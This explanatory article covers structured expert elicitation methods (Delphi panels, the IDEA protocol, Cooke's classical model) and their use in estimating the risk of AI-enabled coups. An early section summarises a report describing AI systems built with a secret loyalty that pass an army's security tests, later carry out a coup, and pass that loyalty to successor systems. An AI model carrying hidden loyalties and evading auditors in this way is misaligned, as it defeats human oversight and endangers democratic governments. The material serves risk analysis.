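# Structured expert elicitation for unprecedented political catastrophes

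## What is structured expert elicitation, and why use it here?

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' quantitative judgments on questions that data cannot settle, and combining them into an answer that decision-makers can use. Engineers, health economists and environmental scientists use it when they must make a decision before better evidence is available. Some researchers now want similar estimates for unprecedented political catastrophes, such as a small group using artificial intelligence (AI) to seize control of a state.

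Suppose a finance ministry or a charitable foundation has to decide how much to spend on preventing such a seizure. An official could estimate the risk of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses. But nobody has yet taken over a country with AI, and a count of zero is compatible with both a negligible risk and a large one that is only now becoming possible. The official still needs a probability, because any budget implies one. A safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to a tenth of the probability times the loss. That is a thousandth of the loss if the probability over twenty years is 1% and a hundredth if it is 10%, so a tenfold disagreement among experts about the probability leads to a tenfold disagreement about the budget.

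### The procedure

Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes expert elicitation as seeking experts' carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), written for health-care decision-makers, counts a method as structured only if the organisers prepare a protocol beforehand and then use it. By that definition, a minister who telephones three professors without a prepared protocol has not carried out a structured elicitation.

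Protocols differ in detail, but the work usually runs like this:

1. The organisers choose the experts by a rule they have set in advance, and make sure that rival views have a place on the panel. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours people who know the subject over people with training in probability and statistics.
2. They define the event or quantity tightly enough that two experts with different numbers disagree about the world and not about the wording.
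3. They train the experts to put beliefs into numbers and warn them about common errors of judgment.
4. They elicit the judgments, with reasons. For a yes-or-no event each expert gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the number of coups in the next decade, the organisers either fix some ranges and ask how probable each one is, or fix some probabilities and ask for the matching values.
5. They combine the answers. The experts may talk their way to a shared figure, or revise anonymously over several rounds, as in a Delphi panel. The organisers may also calculate an average, perhaps with more weight for experts who did well on calibration questions, whose true answers are known.
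6. They document who took part, what each expert answered and how the final figure came about.

The organisers of an expert elicitation want to learn about the world, so they choose people for what they know, and those people can be badly mistaken. An opinion poll is meant to find out what a population thinks, so pollsters draw a representative sample, and a respondent who sincerely reports an opinion cannot be wrong.

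Experts in Uncertainty's *Introducing structured expert judgement* adds two safeguards that a pollster would hardly need. Experts, decision-makers and facilitators should be different people, and the organisers should preserve disagreements that rest on different plausible scientific views. The second safeguard matters a good deal for a question about AI and coups, since an apparent consensus could hide that half the panel thinks the scenario is fanciful.

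Many users of expert opinion do not document their method. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to the body that appraises treatments for the British health service. The reviewers found some form of expert elicitation in 23 of them but specific detail on the method in only four. A written protocol lets outsiders see where a number came from, though it does not make the number accurate. *Reference Case Methods* reports a lack of empirical evidence behind almost all of organisers' choices of method. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats elicited probabilities as an addition to other evidence, and his talk warns against using them as a cheap replacement for research.

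### The event in question

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the strategic side of advanced AI. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy, and focuses on leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. The report uses "coup" for both a sudden seizure of power by officers or other elites, through force or the threat of it, and an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on their own power until none is left. The term "AI-enabled power grab" covers both kinds and means the use of AI by a person or small group to take or keep control of a state outside its constitutional limits.

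Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three changes, all of which depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. First, leaders could replace soldiers, civil servants and company staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Second, someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into its systems. Those systems could then pass an army's security tests and later carry out a coup on that person's behalf, and if they help design their successors, they could build in the same loyalty. Third, a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, which would also make it harder for outsiders to detect a secret loyalty.

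In *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover (AI systems seizing power for themselves) but much more neglected. The report's conclusion describes the risk as "alarmingly high". One funder may take that to mean 2% and another 40%, and the two would fund very different programmes. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan lists the inadequacy of purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty as a key issue, and this seems a clear example. Davidson has also offered rough likelihoods, but these are one author's estimates rather than the result of an elicitation.

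Experts can't yet answer any of this with a number. They need a target question, which is the question the organisers want answered and nobody knows the answer to. It must specify a place, a deadline and a test for deciding the answer. One version might be: before the end of 2045, will a group of fewer than a hundred people take power unconstitutionally in a country that was a democracy in 2025, in a seizure that would have failed without AI?

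That wording still leaves problems. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson called Venezuela the best example of an executive coup from start to finish, but he also said that the point at which such a coup has happened is fuzzy. The clause about AI is even harder to judge, because whoever resolves the question has to imagine the same plot without AI. Experts also need to know what to assume about countermeasures. Davidson and colleagues think that early work could reduce the risk to very low levels, so one panellist might assume that this work will be done while another assumes it won't.

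Loose wording can affect experts' estimates more than any other factor. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Why past coups are a doubtful guide

A forecast that starts from the rate of ordinary coups depends on which countries the analyst counts. Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year, but most happened in countries that mix elements of democracy and autocracy. Coups in robust democracies are very rare, so counting all states gives a much higher starting rate than counting only states like Canada or Denmark.

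A bigger problem comes from the way coups work. In the interview, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to describe a military coup as a struggle over expectations. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, and they want to end up on the winning side. So the plotters take a radio station, announce that the army is with them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. If the bluff works, a tiny force is enough. Davidson and colleagues mention the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the United States, expectations protect the government, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

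In every historical case, plotters had to persuade, deceive or frighten other people. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters may no longer need to do this, and a rate based on past cases could be far too low for the future.

It could also be too high. Machines that reliably refuse unlawful orders might be harder to recruit than frightened soldiers, and Davidson and colleagues expect developers to face pressure to build them that way. The historical record is also more useful for some routes than for others. A president who uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution would be doing much the same as leaders in Venezuela or Hungary have done, with better tools. A private company that secretly builds a drone army has no close historical parallel. An expert can start from historical frequencies but has to adjust them, and nobody has data on how large the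 adjustment should be.

### What a probability for a single event means

When an expert gives a 5% probability to a power grab before 2045, the 5% is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since 2045 will come only once. One way to define this precisely is to imagine drawing one ball at random from an urn with five red balls and 95 white ones. The expert should be indifferent between winning a prize if the power grab happens and winning the same prize if the ball is red.

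No single outcome can show whether the 5% was right. If 2045 passes without a catastrophe, that is consistent with a forecast of 5% or 30%. But organisers can test a set of forecasts from the same person. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls x% likely happen x% of the time.

Calibration is of little use without informativeness, which is roughly how far a forecaster's answers narrow things down. A scholar who predicts between zero and 500 coups in the next decade will almost certainly be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. Experts often make the opposite mistake and give ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of a method that tests experts on questions with known answers from their own fields, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

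The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose four people forecast whether each of ten countries will have a coup next year, and two of the countries do. Ben and Carla identify the same four countries as high-risk, and the two coups happen among those four.

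| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all ten | Yes | 0.160 |
| Ben | 50% for four, 0% for six | Yes | 0.100 |
| Carla | 90% for the same four, 0% for six | No | 0.164 |
| Dan | 50% for all ten | No | 0.250 |

Ana and Ben are both calibrated, but Ben's score is better because his forecasts are more informative. Carla knew exactly as much as Ben about which countries were at greater risk, but she was overconfident and scored slightly worse than Ana, who had not distinguished between the countries at all. Dan's score of 0.25 is what anyone gets by always answering 50%.

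A forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, the score she expects is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her answer affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q.

The same formula shows a weakness in scoring forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance is 2% and a forecaster says 0%. Her error worsens her score by an average of only 0.02², or 0.0004, per question, and it would take several hundred comparable questions to distinguish her reliably from a colleague who correctly said 2%. Yet the difference between 0% and 2% may determine whether a ministry funds any prevention at all.

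### Two kinds of expertise

Answering the target question well requires knowledge of both political institutions and AI. The political questions include when soldiers disobey, how courts and legislatures lose their independence, and which plots collapse on the first day. The AI questions include whether machines could do a soldier's or an official's job by a given date, and whether an auditor could find a secret loyalty in them. Davidson and colleagues evidently wanted both kinds of knowledge, since the reviewers they thank include AI researchers and the political scientists Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, whose work on coups and democratic decline they cite. Davidson himself worked on the speed of AI progress before turning to coups.

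Few people are expert in both coups and AI, probably because the two fields reward such different habits. Scholars of coups learn from decades of cases across many countries, and a careful study of the 1960s is still useful. AI specialists learn from experiments on systems that may be out of date within a year. Until recently, neither group had much professional reason to study the other's subject, and no AI-enabled power grab has occurred from which they could learn about both.

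A panellist who has to give one overall probability will be guessing at part of it. A coup scholar has to guess whether an army could run on machines by 2045, and an AI researcher has to guess whether a president could ignore a supreme court. Organisers can split the question, asking AI specialists how likely the capability is and political scientists what a leader who had it could get away with. That helps, but the political scientists' answers still depend on what the machines can do, which they have to learn from somebody else.

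Experts bring biases as well as knowledge. Soares and colleagues describe how people judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine it. When an event exists only in scenarios, a panellist who has just read a vivid one is clearly at risk of doing this. Soares and colleagues also warn about experts with a stake in the outcome, and many AI specialists work for companies whose executives are among the people who might cause the catastrophe.

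Morgan's article separates topics on which experts have a real basis for prediction from topics on which they do not. Coup scholars and AI specialists each have some basis for predicting their own part of this question, but it is much less clear that anyone has a basis for predicting the whole.

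## How does a Delphi panel work?

In a Delphi panel, a group of experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each expert may then revise their answers in private. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Their paper *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) gives its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of expert opinion.

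The first panel dealt with a catastrophe that had never happened. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After more questionnaires, the range shrank to between 167 and 360. Nobody ever found out whether the true number was in that range. The organisers of a panel on AI-enabled power grabs could likewise see the answers converge without knowing whether they were getting closer to the truth.

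### What each step is for

Suppose the organisers want to estimate the probability that the president of a certain country will remove the last real checks on his power within ten years. They send the question to seven experts separately, and each expert replies with a probability and the reasons for it. Only the organisers know who wrote what. In an ordinary meeting, a junior scholar might hesitate to contradict a retired general, and an employee of an AI company might not want colleagues to hear that she thinks her employer is dangerous. Anonymity reduces both pressures. It also makes it easier for panellists to change their minds later, since none of them has taken a public position.

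The organisers then send everyone a summary of the replies, usually including the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; also known as Olaf Helmer) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range either defend or reconsider them. This can reveal that an expert knows something the others don't or has misread the question.

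This controlled feedback replaces open discussion. Groups that talk freely can do worse than they should, for example because members communicate badly, which Rowe and Wright (1996) call "process loss". The most talkative person in a meeting can take up half the time, whereas a written summary can give every argument the same space. But the organisers can steer the whole panel without any member noticing if they leave out an awkward argument or summarise it badly.

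The experts then answer again, and can correct slips or use evidence that others supplied. The organisers repeat this cycle until they reach a stopping point. They should choose the stopping rule before the first round, because otherwise they could stop at whichever round gave the figure they liked. They can fix the number of rounds, or continue until the answers hardly change or a set share of the panel agrees. Waiting for agreement puts pressure on dissenters to give in, because they learn that the rounds will otherwise continue.

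At the end, the organisers calculate the median or mean of the final answers, so panellists don't have to agree on a figure or endorse one they don't believe. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists this statistical group answer as one of the method's three basic features, along with anonymity and controlled feedback.

### Does it make estimates more accurate?

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which 14 groups gave about 13,000 answers. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate.

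Thirty years later, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the studies that had compared Delphi with other ways of using a group:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups (people answer separately and researchers combine the answers) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups (people discuss the question freely) | 5 | 1 | 2 |

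The evidence that Delphi beats simple averaging is fairly good. If Delphi made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that it beats ordinary meetings is much thinner, since a split at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Counting studies also doesn't show how large the advantage was in each one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having some structure rather than from Delphi's in particular.

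It is also hard to tell which part of the method makes it effective. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there are few validation studies and that these often don't describe the relevant conditions. Many experimenters used simplified versions, in which the kinds of panellists and feedback differed from those in a real panel. This literature gives limited help to an organiser deciding whether to run two rounds or four, or whether to circulate reasons as well as numbers.

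Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) is far more hostile. Sackman argues that the method fails professional standards for questionnaires and tests, that its users choose "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, and that in most cases laypeople's results are indistinguishable from experts'. The later review suggests he was too pessimistic about accuracy, at least for the kinds of questions researchers have tested. His charge that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" is harder to dismiss.

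### Learning and conformity

Answers on a Delphi panel nearly always move closer together. In the RAND experiments, Dalkey found pronounced convergence in most cases, with a wide spread of answers in the first round that shrank in each later one. The experts may be learning from one another, or they may move towards the middle because they feel uncomfortable being far from the group, without learning anything more about the question.

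The table gives the seven experts' first answers on the president's executive coup and two invented versions of what they might answer next.

| Expert | First round | Second round, after a new argument | Second round, after seeing only the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| D | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| E | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| F | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| G | 40% | 30% | 10% |
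| Median | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 11.6% | 13.1% | 5.7% |

In the first version, G explains that a recent law lets the president dismiss judges, which most of the others didn't know. They raise their estimates, and G comes down a little after reading that the army's leaders have publicly opposed the president. In the second version, nobody offers any evidence, and everyone moves towards 5%. The members of that panel learn nothing new about the country, but they end up in much closer agreement, with a range of seven percentage points instead of 39, so a reader who saw only the final round might well trust their estimates more. Conformity has also halved the mean, because the people with the highest estimates moved the furthest.

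The pull towards the middle is especially worrying for unprecedented events. If only one panellist understands how an AI company could hide a loyalty in its systems, that person's estimate will probably be an outlier, so the pull will be strongest on the person with the most relevant knowledge. Readers can't tell from the estimates alone whether an outlier is well informed or just wrong, but the panellists' reasons can help. Experts who can name the argument that changed their answers have probably learned something.

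Convergence also makes agreement weaker evidence. If five experts independently say 5% in the first round, each answer gives some support to the others, but it gives much less if they say 5% in the third round, after seeing twice that the median is 5%. Organisers ought therefore to publish the first-round answers next to the final ones, along with the reasons people gave for changing their answers.

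### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that keeps private estimates but allows open discussion. Experts first investigate the question on their own and give a private estimate. They then see the group's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks them to share evidence, consider the opposite view and clear up differences over wording. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, and they revise their estimates only once, so the pressure to conform has less time to build up. But the discussion can bring back some of the deference that anonymity was supposed to remove, so the quality of the estimates depends heavily on the facilitator.

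For quantities, the protocol uses a four-step question. If the quantity is the number of successful coups worldwide in the next five years, the organisers ask:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will fall between your lowest and highest values?

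Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to counter overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give a range that is too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them think about reasons for a low number and for a high one before they choose a best guess.

The fourth answer lets the organisers compare ranges from experts with different levels of confidence. Suppose an expert answers 4, 19, 10 and 60%. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 10 − 6 × 80/60 = 2, and the upper end becomes 10 + 9 × 80/60 = 22. For convenience, this method assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence, though an expert's actual beliefs may not follow that rule. When the question is whether a single event will happen, the organisers ask only for the lowest and highest plausible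 probabilities and the best guess.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate the damage that criminals could do with AI-assisted cyberattacks. It splits the total damage into parts that are estimated separately: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack. Because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field of risk, it also explores using language models as estimators.

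A similar breakdown could work for some power grabs. To plant a secret loyalty in military AI, someone has to get access to the training process, escape detection by auditors, see the army adopt the system and then give it an order. A panel could estimate how likely each stage is. The breakdown would be harder to apply to a president who weakens courts and newspapers over a decade, because the stages overlap and affect one another. Murray and colleagues say their method may not apply to diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time.

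### A Delphi panel of 272 AI experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. One of these, "power centralization", is close to the subject of power grabs.

The researchers recruited people through their own database of conference attendees and published researchers, nominations by other participants, professional networks, and a public form where experts could nominate themselves. They invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 of those people completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, but they did not need any knowledge of coups or of how democracies break down. Nearly half worked at universities, while only 12 worked for governments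 and nine for leading AI companies.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. In the first round, experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In the second and third, they saw charts of the group's earlier answers, anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their answers. The supplement's example of this feedback includes an AI-written summary, so on at least some questions a language model influenced which arguments stood out. The survey form also showed each expert's previous answers already filled in. This saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest choice, which may have discouraged experts both from conforming to the group and from learning from it.

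For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points an expert put on "catastrophic" are that expert's probability of catastrophic harm. *Severity × Likelihood*, MIT FutureTech's online chart of the results, explains that the same points also give an average severity, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5 and each weighted by its points. For example, an expert who puts 50 points on level 2, 40 on level 3 and 10 on level 5 gives an average of 2.7.

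The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, power centralization had an average severity of 3.47, the fourth highest of the 24 risks, and a mean probability of catastrophic harm of 18.0% (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With pragmatic mitigations, the mean probability fell to 11%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these mitigations short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, so the seven-point drop can't be credited to any particular measure.

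Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The supplement lists 80 people under power centralization, although fewer may have answered in the last round. The interval comes from bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly draw new samples from the people who answered and see how much the average changes. It shows how much the 18% depends on which experts took part, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

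The width of the interval also indicates how much the experts disagreed. With 60 to 80 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of very roughly 25 to 30 percentage points between individual answers, which is large for an average of 18%. For example, 64 experts who said 4% and 16 who said 74% would produce about the same average and spread. The real answers surely didn't split so neatly, but the mean is probably well above what a typical panellist believed. Saeri and colleagues say that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and they name power centralization among the risks with more disagreement.

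It is unclear how the three rounds affected the 18% figure. The paper's main results give one set of severity figures, and none of the 14 supplementary files is devoted to changes between rounds. Some published comments on questions other than the probability of a catastrophe show experts responding to the feedback. One expert credited the other panellists' comments when rating the companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem. Another kept to an unpopular view about who is vulnerable to false information, and told the rest of the panel that they had not thought it through. These comments suggest some learning and some resistance to conformity.

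### Why 18% is not the probability of a power grab

The experts' "18% chance of catastrophe" from "power centralization" covers much more than somebody using AI to seize a state. The full name of the risk is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A few technology companies could fit that description by becoming enormously rich without violating any constitution.

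"Catastrophic" is just as broad, because the scale defines it separately for each of ten areas of harm. It means global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in for democratic norms, more than a million deaths for physical harm, and at least $100 billion for financial loss. An expert who expected AI monopolies to cost other businesses $100 billion by 2030 could put points on "catastrophic" without expecting any political change.

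The financial threshold for "catastrophic" is low, at $100 billion. One panellist, commenting on the separate risk of inequality and unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would reach it if they lost their jobs for one year, even in a future that went well. Published comments on fraud and cyberattacks spread the same threshold over five years, treating losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and claim that the world has already passed that level.

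The comments on power centralization are mostly about economics too. Saeri and colleagues published five, which they chose partly for being representative. One expert cites the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, and another expects big AI firms to drive start-ups out of business. Others discuss rising property prices and the gap between rich and poor countries. Only one describes something close to a political danger, in which AI companies sell data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

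So the 18% includes many outcomes that are not power grabs. It also excludes some power grabs, which means it isn't an upper limit on the probability of one. The scale puts "breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" at level 4, "severe", which doesn't count towards the 18%. If a general used AI to take over one medium-sized democracy, an expert who followed the scale closely would probably put it there.

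Two panellists can give the same probability of catastrophe but disagree widely about how likely a seizure of power is. Imagine that both give power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe. The first puts 17 of those points on huge financial losses and one on authoritarian lock-in. She also puts one of her level-4 points on a takeover of a single country, so she thinks a seizure of power has a probability of 2%. The second puts all 18 points on lock-in and another 15 on a takeover of a single country, so he thinks the probability is 33%.

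The results for the other risks also suggest that many experts had something less than the end of democracy in mind. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%. Together, these figures imply that at least two of the 24 risks should be expected to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The sum holds even if the risks aren't independent, though one disaster could count under several of them. This forecast would be very surprising if each catastrophe meant a million deaths or a global dictatorship, but much less so if a $100 billion loss is enough.

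Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say the outcomes described at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also describe the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They needed a common scale for 24 risks, and finer categories would have lengthened an already long survey. Broad categories are also easier to defend when the aim is to rank risks against one another, as theirs was.

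### Who answered, and what they could know

Even with a precise question, this panel's answer might overstate the risk. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are. Having people rate only the risks in their own areas may have added to this bias, since someone who has chosen to work on power centralization probably takes it more seriously than most. Saeri and colleagues mention both possibilities.

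All the experts, whatever their field, could name the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization was included by 23.5%, the second-highest share after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. So the concern isn't confined to specialists in the subject, but the experts weren't estimating probabilities here, and the whole panel may still be more worried than AI experts in general.

The lack of historical base rates is harder to fix, because another round of questionnaires would not have supplied the missing data. For cybercrime, experts can start from past losses and adjust them. Saeri and colleagues say that power centralization has no such base rates, which makes subjective estimates especially difficult to calibrate. They add that the panel's judgments are broadly in line with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but the two could still differ by up to a factor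 of ten.

The panellists were specialists in AI risk without a track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues chose them because telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge, and they accept that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of experienced forecasters. The study also included no calibration questions, so if a few of the 80 people who rated power centralization were much better judges of probability than the rest, the organisers could not identify them or give their answers more weight.

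## How does Cooke's classical model weight experts?

Some experts on a panel may judge uncertainty much better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s to identify them. The experts answer the target questions and, in the same format, calibration questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers score each expert on the calibration questions, turn the scores into weights, and take a weighted average of the experts' answers to the target questions.

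*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat among the model's uses. Everyone involved commits to the scoring method beforehand (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*).

### Three numbers for each question

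An expert answers each question with three values, called quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest.

Suppose one calibration question is the percentage turnout at an election next month. Eva answers 50, 60 and 70. Her three values divide the possible results into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Felix is more certain and answers 56, 60 and 64. The actual turnout is 66%, which is between Eva's middle and highest values but above Felix's highest.

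One miss is weak evidence against Felix, because the truth should fall outside even a perfectly calibrated expert's outer values on one question in ten. The organisers therefore ask ten or more calibration questions and count how often the truth falls into each of the four intervals.

### Statistical accuracy

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis: that the truth falls into the four intervals independently on each question, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the N calibration questions on which the truth actually fell into each interval, the gap between observed and expected shares is their relative entropy:

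D = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The organisers then calculate T = 2N × D. If the hypothesis is true and N is large, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that shows how large such gaps become by chance. The expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value:

A = probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least T

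Scores range from near 1, when an accurate expert would often do no better, to near 0, when an accurate expert would almost never do this badly.

Over ten questions, Eva's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so her shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. That gives D = 2 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889) = 0.044, T = 0.89 and A = 0.83. Felix's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which give D = 1.36, T = 27.3 and A = 0.000005. The table shows three other possible results.

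| Counts in the four intervals | Truths outside the outer values | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Eva) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 (Felix) | 8 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Eva's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a question to fall below the 5% value. In the table, overconfidence lowers the score far more than excessive caution does. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth still gets 0.55.

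The score does not reward closeness to the truth in itself. De Nooy's (2025) Delft bachelor's thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*, gives an example of two experts with nearly identical ranges. One gave the exact truth as her middle value four times out of ten and scored 0.39, while the other, who had the same counts as Eva, scored 0.83. A truth equal to the middle value counts as falling in the interval below it, so the first expert's exact answers made her results look lopsided. De Nooy advises against ranking experts by small differences in the score, and suggests asking whether one is above 0.05 and the other below it.

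### Information

An expert could do fairly well on statistical accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores how concentrated the answers are relative to a background measure shared by all the experts. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every panellist's values and the truth, and extend it by 10% at each end. The background measure is usually a uniform distribution, which treats every value in this range as equally likely. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, organisers can do the same on a logarithmic scale.

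If rₖ is the share of the range that an expert's kth interval takes up, her information on that question is:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Suppose a third panellist gave the widest answer on turnout, with outer values of 30 and 90. The extended range then runs from 24 to 96, which is 72 points. Eva's two middle intervals each cover 10/72 of that range and her two outer ones each cover 26/72, so her information score on this question is 0.86. Felix's middle intervals are narrower, at 4/72 each, and his score is 1.66. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the calibration questions.

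### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that her statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

w = A × I if A ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The combined distribution for a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

F(x) = Σ wₑFₑ(x) / Σ wₑ

Here Fₑ(x) is expert e's probability that the answer is at most x. Each expert gives only three values, so the organisers fill in the rest by spreading the probability evenly within each interval.

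If the information scores on turnout are typical of all ten questions, Eva's weight before any cut-off is 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.71. Felix's is 0.000005 × 1.66, or about 0.000009. His information score is almost twice hers, but his weight is about one eighty-thousandth of hers. To match her weight, he would need an information score of about 137,000, and making all his ranges ten times narrower would add only about 2 to his score. Information scores make a difference when experts are about equally accurate. For example, someone with Eva's counts and ranges half as wide would get somewhat less than twice her weight.

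Cooke includes the cut-off so that, over a long enough series of questions, an expert maximises her expected score only by stating what she believes. That requirement doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the organisers try different values, score each resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the highest combined score (statistical accuracy times information).

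This often leaves even good experts with a weight of zero. Cooke says these experts have not been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they know. But in about a dozen of the 33 studies discussed below, one person received all the weight. A government that had assembled 15 specialists on coups and AI might be uneasy about publishing one specialist's opinion as the panel's answer.

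### Does performance weighting improve the answers?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 professional studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had four to 21 experts, who answered seven to 17 calibration questions. The obvious alternative is equal weighting, which gives every expert the same influence and needs no calibration questions.

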